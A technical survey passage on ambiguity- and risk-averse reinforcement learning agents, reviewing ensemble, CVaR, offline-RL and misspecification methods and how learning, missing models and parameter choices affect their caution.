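Most of the experiments so far involved small problems in which the agent could list its models. For larger problems, researchers often train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same data. The networks tend to make similar predictions in situations that resemble the data and different predictions in unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their predictions can serve as a rough measure of ambiguity. Some agents respond only to this spread, while others also respond to randomness that every network predicts.

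### Learning to respond to disagreement

Meta-training teaches a single network with memory to handle new tasks by training it on many related ones. The agent is not told which task it faces and must infer it from its observations. Because training maximizes the average return over tasks, the best policy uses the tasks' frequencies in training as model weights and updates them by Bayes' rule, so ordinary meta-training produces ambiguity-neutral agents. In the two-drug example, a network trained on many patients, half of whom respond to each drug, would learn to try one drug and then keep using whichever works.

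Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed the training so that agents would respond to ambiguity. Their agents choose between two urns of ten marbles each, whose colours they can see. A green marble pays 1, a red one costs 1 and a white one pays nothing. Training had two stages:

1. Twenty networks learned separately to estimate the value of choosing each urn, using only green, red and white marbles.
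2. With those networks frozen, a further network, the meta-policy, learned to choose between urns that could also contain blue marbles. Apart from its memory of past choices and rewards, it received only the mean and standard deviation of the twenty estimates for each urn. It therefore had to rely on the networks' disagreement instead of the colours.

Grau-Moya and colleagues repeated the second stage with blue marbles worth −1, 0, 1 or 2. They then tested the agents with yellow marbles, which none of the networks had seen. One urn held only white marbles and the other a mixture of green, red and yellow. For each blue reward, they trained five agents and tested each on 66 mixtures with 100 orderings of the marbles, which gave 33,000 choices.

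The networks' outputs differed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. Agents that had lost rewards on blue marbles then chose the white urn more often, while those that had gained from blue marbles chose it less often. The agents could therefore detect an unfamiliar colour and apply what they had learned from a different one.

However, this is not clear evidence of ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. The meta-policy is also trained to maximize average return, so if unfamiliar marbles always gave a reward of −1 in training, the agent will expect about −1 from them later. Even an ambiguity-neutral agent with this belief would value an urn of four green, two red and four yellow marbles at −0.2 and choose the white urn. A second bet that reverses every payoff could separate the two explanations. Offered an urn of ten yellow marbles, an agent that merely expects them to be bad would accept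 the reversed bet, while an ambiguity-averse agent might refuse both bets. Grau-Moya and colleagues use a similar argument about swapped payoffs to show that no single prior explains Ellsberg's choices, but they did not test their agents this way. They also compared agents trained with different blue rewards, without an ordinary meta-trained agent as a baseline.

In another version, the agents did not see the urns' contents and made 20 draws. All of them started with the urn whose marbles were all the same colour, where one draw reveals the colour of every marble. Their choices differed only after that, when agents with bad experience of blue marbles mostly stayed with the white urn. The agents learned about an urn's contents by drawing from it, but the twenty networks were not trained further, so yellow marbles remained unfamiliar. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that learning about new marbles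 would make the networks agree and turn the ambiguity into risk, but they did not test this.

They also tested agents in a grid world with 20 scattered marbles, some of which were a new grey kind. Across 200 layouts, agents with good experience of blue marbles picked up more grey marbles than agents with bad experience. Both types still collected green marbles and avoided red ones, although the cautious agents collected slightly fewer green marbles because they had to walk around the grey ones. In this test the meta-policy received every network's estimates, and it used both disagreement between the networks and an unusual average as signs of unfamiliarity.

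The paper's risk experiments used a different method, without an ensemble. During training, the environment multiplied the probability of each next state by exp(βV), where V is the agent's own estimate of that state's value, so a negative β made bad states more likely. A KL-penalized adversary with a temperature of −1/β tilts the probabilities in the same way. At β = −1 the agents chose the certain urn most of the time, and as β rose they chose the risky one more often. At β = 0 they were nearly risk-neutral.

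These agents learn the expected value under the tilted probabilities without adding back the adversary's penalty, so they are more cautious than an entropic agent with the same temperature. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of a state worth 10, they would value the action at 0.57 instead of 4.49. The agents knew what every colour was worth, so their caution was about risk rather than ambiguity.

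### Caution while learning

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) studies an agent that is cautious about both uncertainty over which model is true and randomness within each model. The true model is fixed, and the agent's state includes everything it has observed, so it can plan to learn which model is true. The agent maximizes the CVaR of its total return, so a very bad run counts equally whether the cause is an unfavorable model or bad luck.

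In the equivalent game, the adversary can change both the model weights and the transition probabilities. Together, these changes can multiply the probability of any combination of model and run by at most one over the tail fraction. If the tail is the worst 20% of runs, the limit is 5. An adversary that doubles a model's weight can then multiply the probability of a run within that model by at most 2.5.

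A betting game shows why it matters that the model is fixed. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can make six bets of up to 10 each, all with the same unknown chance of winning. The prior has a mean of 10/11, with most of its weight on chances close to 1 and the rest spread over lower ones. A first loss therefore makes further losses much more likely. The probability of losing the first two bets is about 5%, compared with 0.8% in the mean model.

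Rigter and colleagues compared their method with one that also maximizes CVaR but plans in the mean model. When both aimed to improve the worst 3% of runs, the mean-model agent ended those runs with nothing, while their agent kept almost exactly 10 by hardly betting. Betting so little meant giving up much higher average winnings. An ambiguity-neutral agent that learned from its bets finished with 59 on average, though it also ended its worst 3% of runs with nothing.

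In the second task, a car must reach its destination over four types of road with unknown travel times. The table shows the average return in the worst 3% of runs, the worst 20% and all runs.

| Agent | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, maximizes worst 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Learns, maximizes worst 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Mean model, maximizes worst 3% | 20.7 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
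| Mean model, maximizes worst 20% | 4.2 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Learns, maximizes average | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

When the agent that learned aimed to improve the worst 20% of runs, its return in those runs was 6.3 higher than the neutral agent's, but its average return was 11.8 lower. The mean-model agent with the same aim had an even lower average return and did no better than the neutral agent in the worst 20% of runs. When the aim was to improve the worst 3%, the mean-model agent did help in those runs, returning 20.7, compared with 5.6 for the neutral agent and 23.5 for the agent that learned.

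In each of the 2,000 test runs, the true model was a random draw from the agent's own prior, so the tests cannot show how the agent would perform with a wrong prior. They also cannot show how much of the improvement came from caution about models, because none of the agents was averse only to ambiguity. The method is hard to scale because it searches a tree of possible futures, which grows exponentially with the number of steps, and computes new model weights at every branch. The navigation task needed more than three minutes of computation per run.

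*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the agent averse only to uncertainty about the model. It adapts Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one model from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. The adapted algorithms performed more robustly than ordinary Thompson sampling, especially when the agent had little data, which is when this aversion is strongest.

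### Offline learning with an ensemble

The optimizer's curse can lead an agent that learns from a fixed dataset to choose an action that never appears in the data, because a network wrongly predicts a high reward for it. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) try to prevent this with risk aversion alone. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains seven networks to predict the next state and keeps the best five. At each simulated step it does the following:

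1. It samples ten possible next states from the five networks combined.
2. It ranks them by their estimated value and gives more probability to the worst ones, according to a risk measure such as CVaR.
3. It draws the next state from these new probabilities and adds the transition to the training data.

Like a penalty on the total variance of the predictions, the rule responds to both disagreement and randomness without distinguishing between them. This agent is ambiguity-neutral by Van Oosten and Wang's definition because it evaluates actions in the mean model.

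Rigter and colleagues tested which part of the method mattered by removing one part at a time. In the currency task, the agent must exchange 100 units of currency at a randomly changing rate before a deadline. In the HIV task, it chooses drug doses whose effects vary. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
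|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| One network, risk-averse | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Five networks, risk-neutral | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

In the currency task, a single network achieved nearly all of the improvement in the tail. This improvement came from aversion to randomness, because ambiguity was measured by differences between networks. In the HIV task, the ensemble seemed to help more, but results without it varied widely between training runs.

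Disagreement matters more in D4RL, a standard set of recorded movements by simulated robots. The original robots move deterministically, so an agent gains nothing from avoiding randomness in the environment. When the data came from random movements, removing either the risk aversion or the ensemble made training unstable for two of the three robots. But on mixed medium and expert movements for Hopper, a one-legged robot, removing the risk aversion raised the score from 81.6 to 88.6, while removing the ensemble lowered it to 45.8.

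Rigter and colleagues also added random forces like gusts of wind. On one Hopper dataset with strong wind, 1R2R scored 51.4 in the worst 10% of runs, compared with 30.5 without risk aversion. 1R2R did badly on some mixed datasets. On one of these, for a two-legged robot, it scored 10.8 in the worst 10% of runs, while a simple method that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions scored 60.2. Using fifteen networks instead of five mostly gave similar or slightly worse results, although a larger ensemble should measure disagreement better.

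The gusts in these tests followed the same distribution as those in the training data, so the agents did not face a new kind of disturbance. The researchers also chose the CVaR level and the length of the simulated runs for each dataset by testing agents in the real task environment, which is not possible when an agent must learn entirely from recorded data. The scores show that the method can improve bad outcomes, but not whether it does so by keeping the agent out of poorly known states.

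### Acting on disagreement alone

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) presents a rule that responds only to disagreement between models. At each step, the rule draws N models from the agent's beliefs, ranks them by the expected value of the next state, and uses the k-th worst. With N = k = 1, the agent averages over models. A larger N makes the agent more pessimistic, and a larger k makes it less so.

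In the earlier three-model example, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the gamble returns 10, 4 or −20. With N = 10 and k = 2, the rule uses the third model if at least two of the ten draws select it, which happens 26% of the time. The gamble is then worth −2.06, so the agent prefers the safe action worth 3. If data reduce the third model's weight to 0.001 and raise the second's by the same amount, the gamble is worth 4.28 and the agent takes it. The rule therefore responds to evidence. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor does not change the agent's choices.

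Guo and colleagues prove that their rule has a Bellman equation. They contrast this with Lobo and colleagues' mix of mean and CVaR, which is NP-hard to optimize. Guo and colleagues' rule is easier to optimize partly because it draws new models at every step, while Lobo and colleagues assume a fixed one. In theory, the rule is neutral to randomness because it ranks models by expected values. In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate each expectation from ten simulated next states, and they note that using fewer would make the agent averse to randomness as well.

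Many earlier methods subtract a penalty whenever the models predict different next states. Guo and colleagues object that this disagreement is harmless if the states are equally good. Their rule compares the models by value, so it ignores such cases. With the same settings for all 18 D4RL datasets they used, its average score was 88.2, compared with 85.2 for the best earlier method, whose settings varied by task. A method that cuts off simulated runs when disagreement is too high averaged 65.1.

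These were strong results in 2022, but they are average scores in deterministic simulators and provide little evidence about rare failures. Lin and colleagues' averaging method later succeeded, which shows that high average scores in offline learning do not require ambiguity aversion.

The paper also measured how much the models disagreed about the states that the agent visited in simulation. Disagreement fell sharply early in training as the agent moved towards familiar states, then rose slowly as it began to leave them for states with higher predicted values. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the best run in the data scored 45.0 and the trained agent scored 75.6, so the agent had gone well beyond the recorded behaviour. It entered some poorly known states, and much of its improvement may have come from doing so.

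The next table shows how the level of pessimism affected performance. The first number in each cell is the score in the agent's pessimistic simulation, and the second is its score in the real task.

| Model used, out of ten draws | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 91.6 / 106.2 | 33.3 / 82.6 | 63.1 / 70.7 |
| Second worst | 105.2 / 106.8 | 77.2 / 94.2 | 67.3 / 75.6 |
| Third worst | 106.6 / 90.8 | 82.5 / 105.1 | 70.1 / 77.3 |

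Less pessimism raised the simulated score every time, as the theory predicts. It also improved the real scores for Walker2D and HalfCheetah. But with the third-worst model, Hopper's real score dropped and varied much more between training runs, and its simulated score was no longer a cautious estimate of the real one. These problems could not be detected from the simulated scores alone.

### Adding caution after training

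In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) leave the training unchanged and make the agent cautious only when it acts. Before each action, the agent simulates possible futures with its learned models. An adversary shifts every predicted state by a limited distance in the direction that most reduces the state's estimated value, and the agent looks for actions that still work well.

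The adversary's limit is the same for familiar and unfamiliar states and doesn't depend on model disagreement or randomness. This makes the method a worst-case rule over small changes, not an intermediate rule based on model weights. If two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the agent stops simulating that future because the models are no longer reliable there.

Herremans and colleagues tested the method on Hopper and a simulated robot arm called Reacher. After normal training, they changed Hopper's body mass and friction, and the arm's damping and gear ratio. These changes were absent from training, so they test unfamiliar conditions better than gusts that also appear in the training data. Across five trained agents, with 20 runs each per condition, the method reduced the performance loss in every case. The scores are average returns, so they do not show whether the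 worst runs improved.

In one ablation, removing the disagreement threshold made the method perform worse than the original agent on Reacher, probably because it exploited errors in the models. In another, planning without an adversary still helped considerably on Reacher, so some of the gain there came from extra planning rather than caution. On Hopper, the adversary often accounted for all of the improvement.

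The method also needs carefully chosen settings. Its estimates of state values come from training without an adversary, so simulating more steps makes the agent more pessimistic without necessarily bringing it closer to the true worst case. Longer simulations helped Hopper up to a point, but beyond about 70 steps the models' errors grew uncontrollably. Hopper was robust with size limits from 0.045 to 0.075 and did worse at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues tuned the limit and the disagreement threshold by hand until robustness stopped improving. An analyst who does not know what will change after training would have to guess which disturbances to tune against.

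## Whether caution survives learning, missing models and poorly chosen parameters

An ambiguity-averse agent can stop being cautious even if its objective stays the same. The analyst may want this when good evidence has shown that a dangerous model is false. But an agent can be just as incautious because the analyst left the danger out of the model set, or chose a parameter that makes the agent's caution too weak to affect its actions.

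### How much evidence ends the caution

In the earlier three-model example, a gamble returns 10, 4 or −20, a safe action returns 3, and the models start with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the data count against the third model without favouring either of the others, so the first keeps twice the weight of the second. If p is the third model's weight, an entropic agent takes the gamble when

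(1 − p) · [⅔ exp(−10/θ) + ⅓ exp(−4/θ)] + p · exp(20/θ) < exp(−3/θ)

At θ = 10, this is true once p falls below about 3.9%. That takes the odds on the third model from 1:9 to about 1:24, so the data only have to be about 2.7 times as likely under the other models as under the third. The table compares this with other rules. Its last column assumes that each observation is twice as likely under the other models as under the third.

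| Rule | Takes the gamble when p is below | Evidence needed, starting from 10% | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models | 17.9% | None | 0 |
| Entropic, θ = 20 | 9.0% | 1.1 times likelier | 1 |
| Entropic, θ = 10 | 3.9% | 2.7 times likelier | 2 |
| Half mean, half CVaR of the worst 10% | 2.2% | 4.9 times likelier | 3 |
| Entropic, θ = 5 | 0.57% | 19 times likelier | 5 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% only | 0.42% | 27 times likelier | 5 |
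| Entropic, θ = 1 | 1 in 11 billion | 1.2 billion times likelier | 31 |
| Worst case | Never | No amount is enough | – |

Evidence from independent observations multiplies, so even the agent with θ = 1 stops being cautious after 31 observations. A worst-case agent refuses the gamble as long as the third model stays in the set.

Hashidate proves that if an agent sees independent outcomes from one fixed model, and its prior gives some weight to models arbitrarily close to the true one, its posterior concentrates on the true model. The weight on distant models shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. In the limit, the smooth rule values each option at its expected return under the true model, so θ-across no longer matters. Hashidate sees learning as a substitute for ambiguity aversion.

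This result covers doubt about which model is true, but doubt about each model's own probabilities can last forever. For example, an agent with θ-within = 1 values a bet of 1 on a fair coin at −0.43, even if it has seen a million tosses and is certain that the coin is fair.

### Caution that prevents learning

In Hashidate's setting, the agent receives the same data whatever it does, but an agent that learns only from its own actions may never collect the evidence that would change its choice. If two models make the same predictions about the action it keeps choosing, repeating that action doesn't change their relative weights, and the agent stays uncertain about the other actions.

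Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, illustrate this with an urn in which one third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. In every period, the agent bets on a colour, wins 1 if that colour comes up, and learns only whether it won. It considers it equally likely that two thirds, one third or none of the balls are yellow. A bet on black wins one time in three under all three models, so the agent learns nothing from it.

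The agent could try yellow once, continue if it wins, and otherwise return to black. It applies the smooth rule to the expected payoff in each period. With θ = 1 and γ = 0.39, the first bet on yellow is worth 0.037 less than a bet on black, but the option to continue adds 0.044, so the agent tries yellow. At θ = 0.5, the first bet is worth 0.071 less and the option adds only 0.041, so the agent bets on black forever. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, it wins half as often as it could, and nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

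An ambiguity-neutral agent would try yellow at any positive γ, because the first bet doesn't lower its expected payoff. But trying yellow once isn't always enough to find the better colour. The agent with θ = 1 returns to black for good if its first bet loses, which happens a third of the time even when yellow is better.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that if an ambiguity-neutral agent would not experiment, an ambiguity-averse agent with the same beliefs would not either. They also show that when only one action is ambiguous, the averse agent gives up on it at least as early as the neutral agent and is no more likely to settle on the best action. In one of their examples, a monopolist knows how many customers buy at a low price but is unsure whether anyone buys at a high one. An ambiguity-averse monopolist stops testing the high price sooner than a neutral one, even if that price would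 earn more.

Battigalli and colleagues argue that disliking ambiguity need not make an agent experiment more. Such an agent would typically pay more for information if it could simply buy it, but in their setting it can learn only by taking the ambiguous action, which it dislikes. They cite laboratory experiments by Anderson (2012), in which people experimented less than their willingness to pay for information would imply if they were ambiguity-neutral.

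The results assume that actions never affect later states, so a failed experiment harms the agent for only one period. They do not cover experiments that could destroy the agent or cause other permanent harm.

### Dangers outside the model set

A KL-penalized adversary cannot use a model with zero weight, however low the temperature. At θ = 1, the gamble is worth −6.18 if the third model has a weight of one in a million, but 5.09 if the analyst removes that model. Without the third model, the gamble is worth at least 4 at every temperature, so even an extremely cautious agent takes it.

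The same is true of transitions inside a model. Suppose crossing a hazardous cell earns 1 if it is safe and −10 if it ends in a crash, and the records contain only safe crossings. As in the earlier driving task, an agent that relies on observed frequencies estimates the crash probability as zero, so it crosses at any θ-within. With a uniform prior over the crash probability, an agent with θ-within = 2 needs 374 safe crossings in the records before it will cross, while a risk-neutral agent needs 10.

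Analysts can give every conceivable outcome a small positive probability, but at low temperatures the agent's choices may depend on the size of that probability. Each tenfold cut in the worst model's weight raises the gamble's value by about 2.3θ, as long as that model dominates the calculation. Analysts can also use an adversary that moves outcomes instead of changing their probabilities, as Herremans and colleagues' method does by shifting predicted states. Hashidate points out that penalties on such moves require a measure of distance between outcomes, which the analyst has to supply.

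Learning does not repair an incomplete model set. If the prior excludes the true model and everything close to it, so does the posterior. The posterior instead concentrates on the remaining models with the smallest KL divergence from the true model, and the agent can become confident in a false model.

For example, an agent might consider only failure rates of 2% and 20% for a process that actually fails in 5% of trials. A bet pays 1 if a trial succeeds and loses 30 if it fails. After five failures in 100 trials, an agent that started with equal weights favours the 2% model by about 2,360 to 1. Under that model the bet gains 0.38 on average, and an agent with θ-across = 1 takes it because hardly any ambiguity remains between the two models. At the true 5% failure rate, the bet loses 0.55 on average.

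*Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and acts on it. The agent chooses between two options, and its set of models is incomplete. Depending on the problem, the agent's beliefs can settle on the correct model, settle on a wrong one, or never settle.

### Tying caution to how well the models fit

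Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes an agent that becomes more cautious when its models explain the data badly. It updates its model weights by Bayes' rule. For each model, an adversary may change the outcome probabilities at a KL penalty, and the agent averages the resulting values over the models. The temperature after t observations is

θ-within = c · t / LLR

where c is a constant that the analyst chooses. LLR is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the data fit the best distribution in a much broader class than the best of the agent's own models. If the agent's models fit just as well, LLR is zero and the agent trusts them completely.

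In the failure example, the data are about 5.1 times as likely under the observed rate of 5% as under the 2% model, so LLR is about 1.63. With c = 0.5, the temperature is about 31, and the agent values the bet at −0.05 and declines it. If only two of the 100 trials had failed, the 2% model would match the observed rate exactly and the agent would accept.

Lanzani looks for a rule with two properties. It should be safe, meaning that its long-run average return is at most slightly below the highest return that some action guarantees whatever the outcome. And if the agent's models are nearly correct, caution should cause almost no loss beyond that from the traps any learner can fall into. For every decision problem and every margin of error, some value of c achieves both. Rules that respond much more weakly or much more strongly to a poor fit fail in some problems.

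Lanzani also studies an agent that settles on one action whose results its models cannot fully explain. If the agent responds too weakly to this poor fit, it ends up trusting its best-fitting models completely, even though they are wrong. If it responds too strongly, it ends up planning for the worst outcome its models allow. With the formula above, the agent keeps a moderate level of caution that depends on how badly its best model fits.

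Sometimes the agent never settles on one action. Suppose that after the first 100 trials, the agent in the failure example sees outcomes only when it bets. While it declines, t grows but LLR does not, so the temperature rises until the agent bets again. If it continues to favour the 2% model, then with c = 0.5 it bets about 91% of the time in the long run and loses 0.50 per period on average. With c = 0.05, it bets about 9% of the time and loses 0.05. The analyst therefore has to consider the possible losses when choosing c. Lanzani uses similar cycles to explain why a central bank might alternate between cautious and aggressive monetary policy. The cautious policy produces data that fit the bank's models, which encourages the bank to try the aggressive one.

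More caution does not always correct the mistakes that a wrong model causes. In Lanzani's examples, taxpayers who treat a progressive tax as a flat one work too much, and doubting their model reduces the error. But buyers bid too little when they wrongly believe that sellers' asking prices are unrelated to quality, and doubt makes taking part in the market even less attractive to them.

The proposal does not cover some dangers. Lanzani assumes that every possible outcome has a positive probability under every model, so the theory excludes disasters that the agent considers impossible. The agent also considers only the current period's payoff when it acts. Safety is judged by a long-run average, on which a single loss of 1,000 has almost no effect after enough periods.

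### Choosing θ, w and α

An analyst can choose a parameter by starting from a decision whose right answer seems clear. Suppose the agent should refuse the three-model gamble whenever the third model has a weight of at least 1%. An entropic agent does this if θ is about 5.8 or lower. An agent that combines the mean with the CVaR of the worst 10% does it if w is at least about 0.77. Alpha-maxmin cannot express the requirement because it ignores the weights. The values for θ and w apply only to similar problems.

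An analyst can also ask people what they would choose, but one answer may fit several rules. For example, the entropic and alpha-maxmin agents put the same value on a bet on Ellsberg's Urn I. Asking again after the person has seen a small sample from the urn helps to tell these rules apart, because only the entropic agent's value changes much.

Hashidate shows that choices can in principle reveal both temperatures. Suppose a person's choices imply a temperature of 50 for small bets on which all the models agree, and 16.7 for bets where half the variance comes from disagreement between models. Then θ-within is 50 and θ-across is about 10. But the analyst must know which models the person considers and how much weight each one has. Hashidate does not offer a method for estimating the temperatures from real choices.

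Economists also calibrate θ-within from data by asking how hard it would be to detect the adversary's changes, an approach Lanzani traces to Anderson and coauthors (2003). In the earlier example, where the agent reaches a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, the adversary raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.23 at θ = 10 and to 0.94 at θ = 2. With 20 observations, the best test for telling 0.1 from 0.23 is wrong about 21% of the time, while a test for telling 0.1 from 0.94 is almost never wrong. An analyst who wants protection only against models that the data cannot easily rule out would therefore reject θ = 2. Unlike a 95% confidence region, this method provides no guarantee that the true model is within any particular distance. Caution also fades under this method as data accumulate, because keeping the error rate constant requires θ to grow roughly with the square root of the number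 of observations.

Step length also matters, because an agent that treats the model as redrawn at each step becomes less cautious when its stakes are split over many steps, as in the earlier ten-step job. Hansen and Miao show how to scale the aversion parameters so that aversion still has an effect in a limiting version of their model.

Comparing simulated scores is also an unreliable way to choose a parameter, as Lobo and colleagues' cancer study and Guo and colleagues' robot experiments showed.

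### An alpha-maxmin treatment learner

*Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2021) applies alpha-maxmin to the treatment of kidney transplant patients. The drug tacrolimus helps prevent organ rejection but can cause diabetes, so doctors have to choose a dose and decide whether to prescribe insulin. Their past decisions may have depended on aspects of a patient's health that are missing from the records. The data alone cannot show how these hidden factors affected the results, so Saghafian uses several models of them.

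The records cover 407 patients at the Mayo Clinic, who had visits 1, 4 and 12 months after the transplant. Saghafian interpolated the data for the other months. The model set contains four models from a KL ball around a single estimate. Rewards are quality-of-life scores that depend on the patient's diabetes status and tacrolimus level.

Saghafian developed two algorithms. The first estimates each policy's return under every model and then applies the alpha-maxmin formula. The second combines the models earlier, while fitting the value function. It picks its two extreme models by the size of their fitted parameters, and these may not be the models with the lowest and highest returns.

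According to Saghafian, the first algorithm improved on the doctors' treatment by 10% to 42%, depending on α, and the second by 10% to 32%. These figures cannot be right if the rewards are as described. A patient can earn at most 0.95/12 per month, so with a discount factor of 0.95, no treatment plan can be worth more than about 1.58. The estimates for the learned plans range from 1.61 to 2.09, compared with about 1.46 for the doctors' treatment. The true improvement is therefore at most about 9%. The optimizer's curse may have contributed to the error, because the plan with the highest estimated value was chosen.

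The estimates also do not show which α is best. They fall as α rises, partly because a higher α puts more weight on the worst model when scoring each plan. The score of the doctors' treatment falls too, even though the treatment is the same in every comparison.

A simulation provides a better comparison because Saghafian knew the true model. It had 100 patients, ten follow-up periods and ten models, all wrong. Saghafian compared each algorithm's policy with the best policy for the true model. The loss was lowest near α = 0.25 but below 0.6% at every α, so the choice of α made little difference. The true model's parameters were all 0.5 and the wrong models' were random numbers between 0 and 1, which may have favoured a middle value of α. As described, the simulation also generates patients' health independently of their treatment, so no policy would change much. Saghafian declines to draw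 general conclusions from the result.

Saghafian suggests estimating each doctor's α with a questionnaire so that the software could recommend plans to match, since doctors may be more willing to follow advice that reflects their own attitudes. But two identical patients could then receive different treatment because one doctor is more pessimistic than the other.

### When fading caution is a mistake

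The argument for letting caution fade is that ambiguity aversion is a response to ignorance. Once an agent has learned the true model, no ambiguity remains, and further caution only lowers its returns. When the agent with θ = 10 switches to the gamble, the gamble's average return is 6.90, more than twice the safe action's. An agent that faces many such choices and can recover from a loss would give up a lot of return by always refusing the gamble.

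But the evidence can be misleading, and the agent may not get a second chance. If the third model is true, the chance that the data ever become k times as likely under the other models as under it is at most 1/k. The agent with θ = 10 needs evidence of only 2.7 to 1, so the upper bound on its chance of being misled is 37%. The bound falls to about 5% at θ = 5 and to less than one in a billion at θ = 1. None of these bounds applies if the danger is missing from the model set.

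If the −20 already includes all the lasting harm, an averaging agent with sound beliefs can weigh it correctly without ambiguity aversion, but it also has to consider waiting. When the third model's weight is 3.9%, even an ambiguity-neutral agent would give up to 0.90 to learn whether that model is true before gambling. Planners that treat the model as redrawn at every step assign no value to this information, so they can commit to an irreversible action too early.

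The reluctance to experiment that Battigalli and colleagues describe can also be harmful or useful, depending on whether the action is reversible. A monopolist loses little by testing a high price for a week, so extra caution mostly reduces its profit. If the test could cause permanent damage, the same caution might prevent a disaster.

One possible safeguard is to set a minimum weight for a dangerous model. With a minimum of 4%, the agent with θ = 10 would never take the gamble, but like a worst-case agent, it would still refuse after a million observations against the third model. A less drastic option is to lower the temperature for irreversible actions. Lowering θ from 10 to 5 for those actions would raise the evidence required for this gamble from 2.7:1 to about 19:1.
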